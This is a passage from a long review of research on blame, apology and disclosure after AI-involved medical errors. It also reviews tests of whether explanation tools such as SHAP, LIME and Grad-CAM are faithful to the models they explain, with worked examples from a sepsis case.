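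That research is less useful where AI differs. Someone can eventually explain what went wrong in most ordinary errors, so the research offers little evidence about how people live with an explanation that stays incomplete. There is also usually a person who made the mistake and can apologise. And a patient in the insulin scenario would not have to wonder whether the same nurse was treating thousands of other people the same way. Patients harmed by a faulty implant may be a closer comparison, because a distant company holds much of the evidence and other people have the same product. But an AI system can rate someone as low risk or write a false illness into their notes, which an implant cannot, and patients may take those errors more personally.

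Researchers could recruit patients through hospitals such as MedStar that mark safety reports as involving AI. The hospitals could invite affected patients to an interview some months after the disclosure meeting. These interviews would still miss patients whose hospital never noticed the AI's role or never told them about it.

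## Experiments on blame, apology and disclosure

In interviews, patients said they would forgive a doctor's error sooner than a machine's. Experiments can measure how big the difference is. Most are vignette experiments, in which researchers write a short account of a fictional injury, randomly assign people to read versions that differ in one detail, and compare their reactions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a large difference in their reactions probably comes from that detail. Causes are harder to separate in real cases, because hospitals that rely heavily on AI also differ from others in their patients, staff and budgets.

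Real cases are also hard to study. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements or take years to reach a verdict, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

The main weakness of these experiments, as with the interviews, is that people are only imagining an injury. Saying they would sue commits them to nothing, so they say it far more often than injured patients actually sue. In one experiment described below, people who read about a physician's error rated their likelihood of taking legal action slightly above the middle of the scale, while only 5% of the events in the Massachusetts disclosure programme led to claims or lawsuits. The comparison is loose because the injuries differed and the Massachusetts hospitals offered explanations and sometimes money, but it is a good reason not to take the absolute levels in the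 experiments literally.

Differences between versions are more trustworthy, since readers of each version probably exaggerate by about the same amount. But the word "AI" stands out in a short story and might matter less to someone who has just spent three weeks in hospital.

### How much the doctor took part

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 299 people, nearly all British, read about an adverse event that involved AI alone, AI with a physician reviewing its output, or a physician alone. They rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action, probably on scales from 1 to 7.

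The hospital's mean responsibility rating was 5.80 for AI alone, 5.10 for AI with physician review and 4.67 for a physician alone. Complaints and legal action followed the same order, and every difference was statistically significant, though some only narrowly. The gap between AI alone and a physician alone is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is substantial for a change of a few words. But people who read about a physician's error still held the hospital fairly responsible.

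The second experiment, with 602 people, mostly from the UK and the US, divided physician involvement more finely, with three kinds of collaboration between AI alone and a physician alone. In the autonomous version, AI did the main task and the physician had a limited oversight role. In the sequential version, AI produced an output and the physician then reviewed or built on it. In the interactive version, the physician read the whole image and used the AI's input in an independent assessment.

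| Who did the work | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only the interactive version significantly reduced responsibility and complaints compared with AI alone, bringing both close to the level for a physician alone. For legal action, the interactive version did not differ significantly from AI alone (p = .068, just above the conventional .05 threshold) or from a physician alone (p = .168), so the experiment leaves open whether a fully involved physician makes people less inclined to sue.

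Active collaboration by physicians significantly reduced only responsibility and complaints, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* correctly reports. A news summary from Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, which funded the research, also included legal action among the "negative reactions" that collaboration reduced. The three questions overlap, though. In the first experiment, answers on complaints and legal action had a correlation of 0.87, so both may largely reflect the same displeasure.

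Doctors commonly check an AI's output, and a hospital would naturally mention this after an error, but doing so may not help it much. Physician review helped the hospital in the first experiment. In the second, responsibility scores were only slightly lower for the sequential version than for AI alone, and the difference could easily be chance (p = .177). People may give little credit for a check they suspect was cursory.

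Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This advice is sound only if the description is true. In Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis case, staff delayed a senior review because of a low score, and calling this collaboration would mislead the patient. A hospital that wants the public's more lenient reaction has to pay a physician to read the whole image, which may use up the time the AI was meant to save.

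Choi and colleagues varied the workflow but not what the hospital said afterwards. The researchers told participants, as a fact, how the work was divided, whereas an injured patient would hear this from the hospital and might not believe it.

### An opposite result from marketing

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports that consumers are more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm caused the failure than when a person did. They see an algorithm as having less of a mind than a person, so they hold it less responsible, and some of this leniency extends to the brand.

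But the effect weakens or reverses when the algorithm seems human, uses machine learning, or does a subjective or interactive task. Most clinical AI uses machine learning, and many people would consider diagnosis at least partly subjective, so these exceptions cover most of the tools that matter here. The two findings may therefore be compatible. A hospital that blames a "computer error" to seem less culpable would be relying on the result that least fits its situation.

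In *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026) plan to ask about 300 Romanian adults to judge the responsibility of the surgeon, the hospital, the AI developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty as AI takes over more of the planning of facial surgery. They have published the design but no results.

### Mock jurors and the AI's error rates

American researchers have focused on the doctor, whom a jury may have to judge. In an early experiment, legal scholars at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich gave 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected AI advice to provide standard or non-standard care. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, physicians who follow AI advice to provide non-standard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many people assume.

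Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality, and whether the AI's known error rates affect that judgment. They recruited 652 people to judge a case about a brain bleed and 682 to judge one about cancer. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient or family. AuntMinnie reported the study in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

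| What participants read about the AI | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but is wrong about 50% of the scans it flags | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found was judged significantly more harshly than one who worked without AI. When the AI had made the same mistake, there was no clear difference. Stating the error rates helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case by 16 points when both had missed the bleed and by 24 when only the radiologist had. In the cancer case, the changes were 7 and 6 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

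The error rates are a brief performance-level explanation, and they changed how people judged an individual doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's view that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn otherwise. That fits the 50% figure well, because people have little reason to blame a doctor for overruling a tool whose alarms are false half the time. It fits the 1% figure less well, because a tool that is wrong about only one in a hundred of the scans it clears sounds very good. People may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable tool missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

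That reasoning could mislead them, because the percentage depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The AI flags 15 of the 25 and misses 10, and it also wrongly flags 15 healthy scans. It is therefore wrong about 10 of the 970 scans it cleared, or about 1%, and 15 of the 30 it flagged, or 50%. These are the two error rates in the experiment, yet this tool misses 40% of all bleeds. A family told "it is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears" would get a very different impression from one told "it misses 40 bleeds in every 100", though both statements would be true. Hospitals that cite an error rate after an injury should include the share of patients with the condition whom the tool misses, since the injured person was one of them.

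Bernstein and colleagues then studied how the radiologist's use of the AI affected blame. In the new version of the brain bleed case, the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. Doctors then gave the patient, a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke, a drug that made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing about the flag. Others read that the radiologist looked at it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

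The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study. Choi and colleagues found that the interactive version brought the hospital's responsibility back to about the level for a physician alone. Both findings suggest that people want the doctor to have formed an independent opinion. The findings are more convincing together because the teams put different questions to different groups. However, the patient in the scan case had the same injury either way, and a second look does not protect patients if it reaches the same wrong answer.

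In the account from Penn State, Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that if disagreeing with AI is legally dangerous, radiologists will be tempted to go along with false alarms, and patients will face extra scans, tests and anxiety.

These participants did not hear from lawyers or experts or discuss the case with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. They also judged only the radiologist, so the experiments cannot show whether they would rather have blamed the hospital or the vendor, or whether a frank account from either would have changed their minds.

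### Apologies that accept or shift the blame

Most experiments on apologies after AI errors involve a chatbot or robot apologising for itself. *AI Apology* (2024) reviewed this research, including experiments with smart speakers and robot pharmacy assistants. It found that a system that takes the blame usually regains more trust than one that blames something else, and that blaming the user works badly. Some results conflict with this pattern. One proposed explanation is that an apology works best when it puts the blame where the listener thinks it belongs, but the review found no direct test of this.

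The closest of these experiments to medicine is in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025). The researchers asked 512 people in China, mostly in their twenties and thirties, to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil supplements. The AI gave advice that conflicted with what participants already knew. It then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for not providing enough. It also offered either facts or sympathy, and appeared as either a human-like doctor or an ordinary chat window.

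On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the error and recovered only to 3.88, so people regained about a third of what they had lost. It made little difference whether the AI blamed itself (average trust 3.99) or the user (3.77), and this choice accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. Every group received a response, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned if the AI had said nothing.

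Within that average, blaming the user did clear damage only when the AI looked like a plain chat window. When the AI had a human-like face, blaming the user did no worse than taking the blame. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, an earlier experiment in which 193 people played an investment game, appears to conflict with this. According to Chen and colleagues' account of that experiment, trust fell least when a machine-like adviser blamed outside causes.

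Chen and colleagues conclude that AI doctors do not always need to accept full responsibility, and can pair an external explanation with emotional support. This is poor advice for disclosing harm. A hospital should establish whether the patient left out important information before deciding whom to blame. If sympathetic wording made a false accusation easier to accept, it would leave the patient worse off, however much trust it restored.

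### Explaining the error

Other experiments compare apologising with explaining. Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche had 261 people use a conversational agent that made a mistake. The agent then apologised, asked where it had gone wrong, showed which inputs had influenced its answer, or offered alternative options. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* reports that all four approaches restored people's stated trust to a similar degree, but that more people kept using the agent after the explanation-based ones. Unlike most of this research, the experiment measured people's behaviour as well as their stated trust.

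A company with a chatbot can sensibly aim to keep people using it, but that aim is doubtful after an injury, when a patient might reasonably decide never to rely on the tool again. An explanation that keeps people using a system also does not help them if it misdescribes how the system works.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a stock phrase, an expression of empathy and an explanation of the error. They generally preferred the explanation, but their preferences were clearer for biased answers and factual errors than for hallucinations. One participant distinguished mixing up a time zone from "making an entirely fictional article up". An explanation can reassure people that a mistake was limited, but someone who learns that the system invented a source may doubt everything else it produces, including the explanation. The London patient whose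 record contained an invented hospital would have had similar reason for doubt.

Participants in this study also distinguished between blaming the code, the programmer and the company. When a chatbot says "I made a mistake", it is unclear which of them is accepting responsibility. The same is true when a clinician says "the system made a mistake", and patients in the interviews particularly wanted to know who would answer for the error.

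### Who apologises, and what they can promise

There is less evidence on who should deliver the message. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes a University of Kansas experiment about a fictional chocolate company whose bars had made customers ill. Participants found the company's statement less credible when they believed AI had written it. This is a reason for hospitals to be cautious about drafting disclosure letters with a language model, especially if the letter concerns an error by another one.

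None of these researchers compared apologies from a clinician, the hospital, the vendor and the machine after the same medical injury. The case for having a doctor apologise in person therefore rests on interviews and research into ordinary errors.

Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of 40 studies, that people think humans learn from their mistakes and AI does not. This belief makes trust in AI harder to repair, because people value an apology partly for the expectation that the person apologizing will do better.

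The belief that an AI tool does not learn from its mistakes is partly right. A clinical model usually stays the same until its maker changes it, so one patient's injury does not change how it works. But once the maker corrects a fault, every hospital that installs the new version benefits, whereas a doctor may share a lesson with only a few colleagues. A hospital can respond by telling the patient who is responsible for changing the tool, what they have changed and how the hospital will check the result. Saying that "the system is always learning" would not help, and it would be false of most such tools.

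### Do apologies prevent lawsuits?

Research on ordinary medical harm gives some idea of how much an apology can achieve. Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*, adapted ten real accounts of disappointing care from Reddit. In some versions, they added a sentence in which the caregiver expressed remorse, admitted responsibility or offered to repair the damage. In others, they added nothing. In one experiment, 395 Americans rated how likely they would be to sue, and in another, 720 chose which of two cases they would sue over.

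No type of apology had a significant overall effect in either experiment. People responded mainly to how badly the patient had suffered, with physical and emotional damage each mattering separately. The apology was associated with the intention to sue in only one of the ten cases, a diagnostic error that caused permanent harm. With ten cases tested, that single result could be due to chance.

This is consistent with the fall in claims at Michigan, where patients got an investigation and sometimes money along with the apology. A single written sentence is a weak version of that, and patients who read it can't see a face, hear a tone of voice or ask questions. Arbel-Groissman and colleagues warn against concluding that apologies never help. Still, a hospital probably won't avoid a lawsuit over AI by adding "we are sorry" to a letter.

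The severity of the harm may also affect what an apology needs to contain. AUT's *In healthcare, "sorry" may not be enough*, which covers research in Taiwan, reports that explicitly acknowledging responsibility is especially important when harm is severe, while reassurance about the relationship may matter more after a minor error. If this also holds for AI, patients most need an admission of responsibility after severe harm, when hospitals and vendors most want to avoid making one.

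### Explaining AI before surgery

Two studies are closer to real conversations between staff and patients, though neither tests disclosing harm involving AI. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, ran a randomised trial with 120 adults awaiting planned surgery in Ağrı, Turkey. A nurse spoke to each of them for five to seven minutes. Half heard that AI may support staff but does not replace them, that the care team remains responsible for decisions, and that information from AI can be general or uncertain. The other half discussed routine preparation for surgery.

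Patients who heard about AI were less anxious afterwards, averaging 9.28 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 12.48 in the other group. They also felt more in control and reported more trust in the team. Anxiety fell by at least two points in 48 of the 60 patients who heard about AI and in only one of the other 60.

Such a sharp contrast is surprising, because nobody used AI in these patients' care and it is hard to see why so much of their fear of an operation would have been about AI. The patients and nurses knew which conversation each patient was having, and the patients filled in the questionnaire straight afterwards, so some may have given the answers they thought the nurse wanted. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen warn of this and do not claim a lasting benefit. The trial shows that staff can explain AI and human responsibility in a few minutes without alarming people. It involved no error,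 injury or apology, and a patient who has heard that the care team remains responsible may be angrier if the team later blames the software.

### What people value in a doctor's disclosure

*Error disclosure* (2025) examines what doctors say after an error that didn't involve AI. In the scenario, the care team overlooks a worrying mammogram report for a year, and the patient, played by an actress on video, returns with a lump in her breast. She asks whether the lump was visible the year before, becomes tearful, and says she no longer trusts the medical system. The researchers recorded 102 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) replying to her, and panels of laypeople rated each reply on a five-point scale.

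Ninety percent of the residents apologised and 96% expressed some empathy, but only 58% acknowledged that the patient's care had been delayed. The laypeople gave higher ratings to replies that included accountability (regression coefficient 0.48), personal regret (0.47), an apology (0.34) or a plan to prevent future mistakes (0.34). Only 14% of the residents mentioned their own feelings, so personal regret was rare. Residents who played the error down or pointed out that everyone makes mistakes tended to get lower ratings, but there were too few of them to be sure of a difference.

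The residents chose their own words, so this is not an experiment on wording. Those who accepted responsibility may also have sounded warmer or spoken more clearly. The raters were not patients in this case, but earlier research found that laypeople's ratings were consistent with those of people harmed by medical care. This partly answers the usual objection to studies that ask people to imagine an injury.

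Accountability is also the element that AI complicates most. One resident told the patient that failing to follow up the report was "absolutely my fault." When image-reading software has missed the tumour, the doctor often could not truthfully say that, but could say, "We relied on a program to help read your scan, and that was our decision." Nobody yet knows whether patients would value this as highly as a personal admission. Researchers could test this by keeping the same actress and rating scale, changing the case so that the software missed the tumour, and randomly assigning laypeople to hear one statement or the other.

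## Tests of explanation tools for risk scores and medical images

A patient who hears that staff relied on a program will often ask why the program got it wrong. Several widely used software tools generate explanations for a single score or scan. Researchers call these explanations post-hoc because the tools analyze a finished model after it has produced its output. Whether a hospital can repeat such an explanation to a patient depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computed. An unfaithful explanation can sound sensible, and a family has no way to tell that it is wrong.

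### Dividing the credit for a risk score

The best-known tool for explaining risk scores is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a form of feature attribution based on game theory. In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add across every order in which the team could have assembled. SHAP uses this rule to divide a patient's risk score among the pieces of data used to calculate it.

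Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis patient can illustrate the calculation, with invented numbers. Suppose the triage program registers her confusion this time, and uses only her heart rate and mental state. It gives the average emergency patient a risk of 10%. From her normal heart rate alone, it would estimate her risk at 4%, and from her confusion alone, 22%. Using both, it estimates 6%.

| Order in which the program learns the facts | Effect of heart rate | Effect of confusion |
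|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, then confusion | 10% to 4%: −6 | 4% to 6%: +2 |
| Confusion, then heart rate | 22% to 6%: −16 | 10% to 22%: +12 |
| Average | −11 | +7 |

Heart rate contributes minus 11 points and confusion plus 7, which add up to the drop of 4 from the average patient's 10% to her 6%. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, give the formula for any number of inputs. In slightly simplified notation, the contribution of input *i* is:

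$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the score when the program is given only the inputs in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, which is one half when there are two inputs. Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so the software usually uses a sample of them. Most programs cannot run with a value missing, so SHAP replaces each missing value with values from other patients and averages the results.

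For this patient, SHAP is correct and useful in pointing to the heart rate, but it does not show that a beta-blocker had lowered it, because the program never received her drug list. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns that SHAP values describe a model's predictions and do not establish causes. Someone with medical knowledge has to look at the minus 11 and ask why a woman with sepsis had a normal pulse.

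The plus 7 is easy to misread. If a doctor told her that confusion had added seven points to her score, the arithmetic would be right, but she might reasonably conclude that she would have scored minus 1% without the confusion. Once the program had her heart rate, her confusion changed the risk estimate by only two points.

### Simpler models, heat maps and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one. It makes hundreds of altered copies of the patient's data, runs them through the complicated model, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The numbers in that formula are the explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a patient whose predicted risk of heart disease was low. LIME assigned minus 0.13 to the absence of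 chest pain on exercise and plus 0.19 to a flat segment in the heart tracing. Unlike SHAP's figures, LIME's need not add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and a new batch of altered copies can produce a different explanation for the same patient.

LIME's straight-line formula may also fit the model badly. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the formula typically accounted for just over half of the variation in the model's output around a case, and for less than half in a fifth of cases.

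For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM is the most common method. An image network reduces a picture to a coarse grid of features. For a given diagnosis, Grad-CAM weights each feature by how strongly it raises the score for that diagnosis, adds up the results in each grid square, and colours the squares with the most evidence in favour. One network in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reduces an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10, so the map cannot pick out very small details. The map also shows only where the evidence was, not how the network used it.

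A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a heart rate of 98, the program would have raised an alert". Investigators can get the same kind of statement from a replay with altered inputs, but counterfactual software searches for the change automatically. Clinicians seem to like the format. In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated counterfactuals 4.2 out of 5 and LIME 3.1, with one calling LIME too technical for routine use. But one statement they saw, "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", describes the program's estimate, and a patient would naturally take it as a promise about their heart. The clinicians gave their highest rating, 4.5, to a SHAP chart of which inputs matter across all patients, which cannot explain the result for any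 particular patient.

### Early tests of heat maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it is unsafe to judge heat maps by whether they look right, as people had long done. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none were left. A faithful map should have changed drastically. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, and so passed.

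The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that these results depend on the task and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. The method may be better than it first seemed, but the original warning about judging explanations by eye still holds.

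A heat map can depend on the model and still fail to show where the disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings, using outlines drawn by other radiologists as the reference. A map scored a hit when its brightest point fell inside the outline. According to the July 2022 preprint, the hit rate of the best method, Grad-CAM, was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. The network was excellent at recognising medical devices such as tubes, but the brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

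Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell whether the map or the network was at fault. This distinction matters a great deal after an injury. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the drain, which an investigator would need to see, but this kind of test would count the map as a miss.

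In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps can reveal such a shortcut to someone who does not suspect it. On hand X-rays used to estimate a child's age, they stamped a hospital's tag on every image of a child before puberty, so the network learned to rely on the tag. They trained other networks to rely on stripes or a blurred background. When the tag was in the image, the maps generally highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that ignored it, so an investigator could wrongly blame the tag. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the network was defective. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

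The same researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a defective model was 3 out of 5 with heat maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. After a warning, only a method that tests for concepts chosen by the user brought the median down to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way of comparing the tools and argued that some may detect unsuspected shortcuts after all. Even so, these tools are most useful to an investigator who already has a suspicion to check.

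### What the 2026 tests add

Newer tests are larger, and some address the more practical question of whether an explanation can serve as a warning that a particular output is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities they flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

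If heat maps helped to identify false flags, the maps for correct flags should have been more concentrated on the chest than the maps for false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, this concentration scored 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks at the hospital where they were trained. The networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the heat-map measure to a check based on confidence did not improve the score by more than 0.011 at any site. For one network, the relation between concentration and correctness was reversed in Hanoi, so a check calibrated at the first hospital was worse at detecting errors there.

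The measure is rather crude, because a map can fall within the chest and still highlight the wrong lung, and the researchers did not test how radiologists would use the maps. The result still makes sense, because in one of the two networks the values on the full map add up to the diagnosis score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows how the evidence for the answer is distributed across the image, but it is not an independent check on that answer. A confident mistake rests on strong evidence somewhere in the chest, just as a correct answer does. Both networks' maps also passed the randomisation test from 2018, so a map can depend on what the network learned and still show no sign that the answer is wrong.

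The score was more informative for abnormalities that the networks missed. These tended to score closer to the threshold for an alert than correct negatives did. A patient whose tumour was missed might learn more from hearing that its score fell just below that threshold than from seeing a coloured picture.

Results for numerical records are more encouraging. Fan and colleagues tested six methods on intensive-care data, using three networks and three predictions, including death in hospital. They removed the inputs that a method ranked as important and measured how much the prediction changed, then repeated this with the inputs ranked as unimportant. A faithful ranking should produce a large change in the first case and a small one in the second. SHAP did better than random highlighting in all nine combinations of network and prediction, while LIME did worse than random highlighting in three.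 Integrated Gradients did better than SHAP in seven of the nine. It tracks how the output changes as the data move in small steps from a neutral starting point to the patient's real values.

Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME, partly because explaining all 137,778 patients in one dataset would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. That is about eight seconds per patient with SHAP and two with LIME, which is fast enough for investigating a single injury. Access is a bigger problem, because Integrated Gradients needs the network's internal calculations, which a vendor may be unwilling to share. SHAP and LIME need only the ability to run the program, so a hospital without the vendor's help may have to use these weaker methods.

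Removal tests, like replays with altered inputs, can produce patient data unlike any the model was trained on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that the results depend on how much is removed, what replaces it, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted answer or the true one. SHAP's nine wins out of nine therefore show that its rankings contain real information about these models, but not that its figures for any given patient are right.

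Most explanation tools have not undergone even these tests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) found 14 eligible studies up to January 2026. Five judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible, seven measured their quality on the developers' own data, and two tested them on data from elsewhere. None examined whether the explanations helped radiologists. In the one benchmark of standard heat maps, three methods put their brightest point on the lesion in 30% to 41% of cases.

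Newer models do not necessarily produce better heat maps. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested medical models that handle both images and text, partly by covering one small patch of an image at a time to see whether the answer depended on the highlighted patches. The maps from all of these models failed at least one of three tests, while those from ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. Researchers have become much better at testing heat maps since 2022, but there is little sign that the maps have become fit to show a patient.

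### One output, several explanations

Two reasonable explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled way in which people resolved it. Explanations of sepsis models can also disagree. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, the explanation method SHAP tended to emphasise laboratory results, while the network's attention weights, which indicate where its processing is concentrated, sometimes favoured frequently measured vital signs. The paper describes this as unsurprising because the two methods answer different questions, but a patient has usually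 asked only one of them.

Models can also rely on different inputs to reach the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. The three inputs that SHAP ranked as most important differed by at least one in 76.8% of these pairs, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a similar result for three models that analyzed lung scans. Their predictions had correlations above 0.99, but their LIME explanations had correlations below 0.26. LIME's instability may account for some of the difference between the explanations.

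Different models may rely on different things, so such disagreement is not necessarily a fault in the tools. But it means a hospital cannot explain an old output by running SHAP on the vendor's updated model, even if the new model gives the patient the same score.

### Explanations from someone with an interest in the outcome

Being able to choose among explanations is fairly harmless when everyone wants the same thing, but much less so when one party stands to lose money. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that these tools cannot serve their intended legal purpose when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests.

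They argue that people want explanations in order to trust or contest a decision, and that an explanation serves either purpose only if it is true. But in their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Each method makes assumptions about what counts as a reason, and several sets of assumptions are defensible. Whoever produces the explanation can therefore choose the method, its settings, the comparison group and even the model to get an account that suits them and that nobody can prove wrong.

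Bordt and colleagues found that four explanation methods gave clearly different rankings of what had mattered when applied to the same person and model. On a standard set of credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that one such explanation might be enough for someone refused by an automated check, but a company with 100 to choose from can pick the one least embarrassing to itself.

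A vendor has similar freedom in the sepsis case when choosing the comparison group. SHAP explains why a patient's score differs from the average for that group, so the explanation depends on which group is chosen. The figures below are invented.

| | Compared with all emergency patients | Compared with patients on beta-blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 10% | 5% |
| Knowing only her heart rate | 4% | 4% |
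| Knowing only her confusion | 22% | 8% |
| Knowing both | 6% | 6% |
| Contribution of heart rate | −11 | −1.5 |
| Contribution of confusion | +7 | +2.5 |

Both calculations are correct. In the left-hand comparison, the program missed her sepsis because it relied heavily on her normal heart rate, but in the right-hand one, her heart rate hardly mattered because the other patients had slow heart rates too. Without lying or tampering with anything, a vendor defending a claim could present the right-hand column, add that the program had counted her confusion as a warning sign, and leave the family thinking that it had worked properly.

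The hospital also has interests. If it hopes to recover its costs from the vendor, it will prefer the left-hand column. If it is defending its own choice of alert threshold, it may like an explanation that emphasizes what a nurse failed to enter. Bordt and colleagues regard medical diagnosis as largely cooperative, and cite a company that works closely with doctors on a tool for detecting skin cancer. Their view is fair while the tool is in development, but once a patient has been injured, the company and those doctors may be on opposite sides of a lawsuit, with the patient opposing both.

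Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the explanations. Even checking that an explanation relates to the model requires permission to run the model, and an examiner with that permission can test its behaviour directly. This is sound advice for settling a dispute, and it favours replay over SHAP. But they go a little too far in calling the explanations useless once the examiner can run the model. A sepsis model may have dozens of inputs, and an attribution can help the examiner choose which one to alter first. An independent examiner could also fix the method and the comparison group before seeing any results. That would remove much of the freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues, but there would still be no single right answer.

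### The defence of post-hoc explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanation tools only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that they still have value. They point out that scientists learn a great deal from models and idealisations that are literally false, and that doctors depend on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgments.

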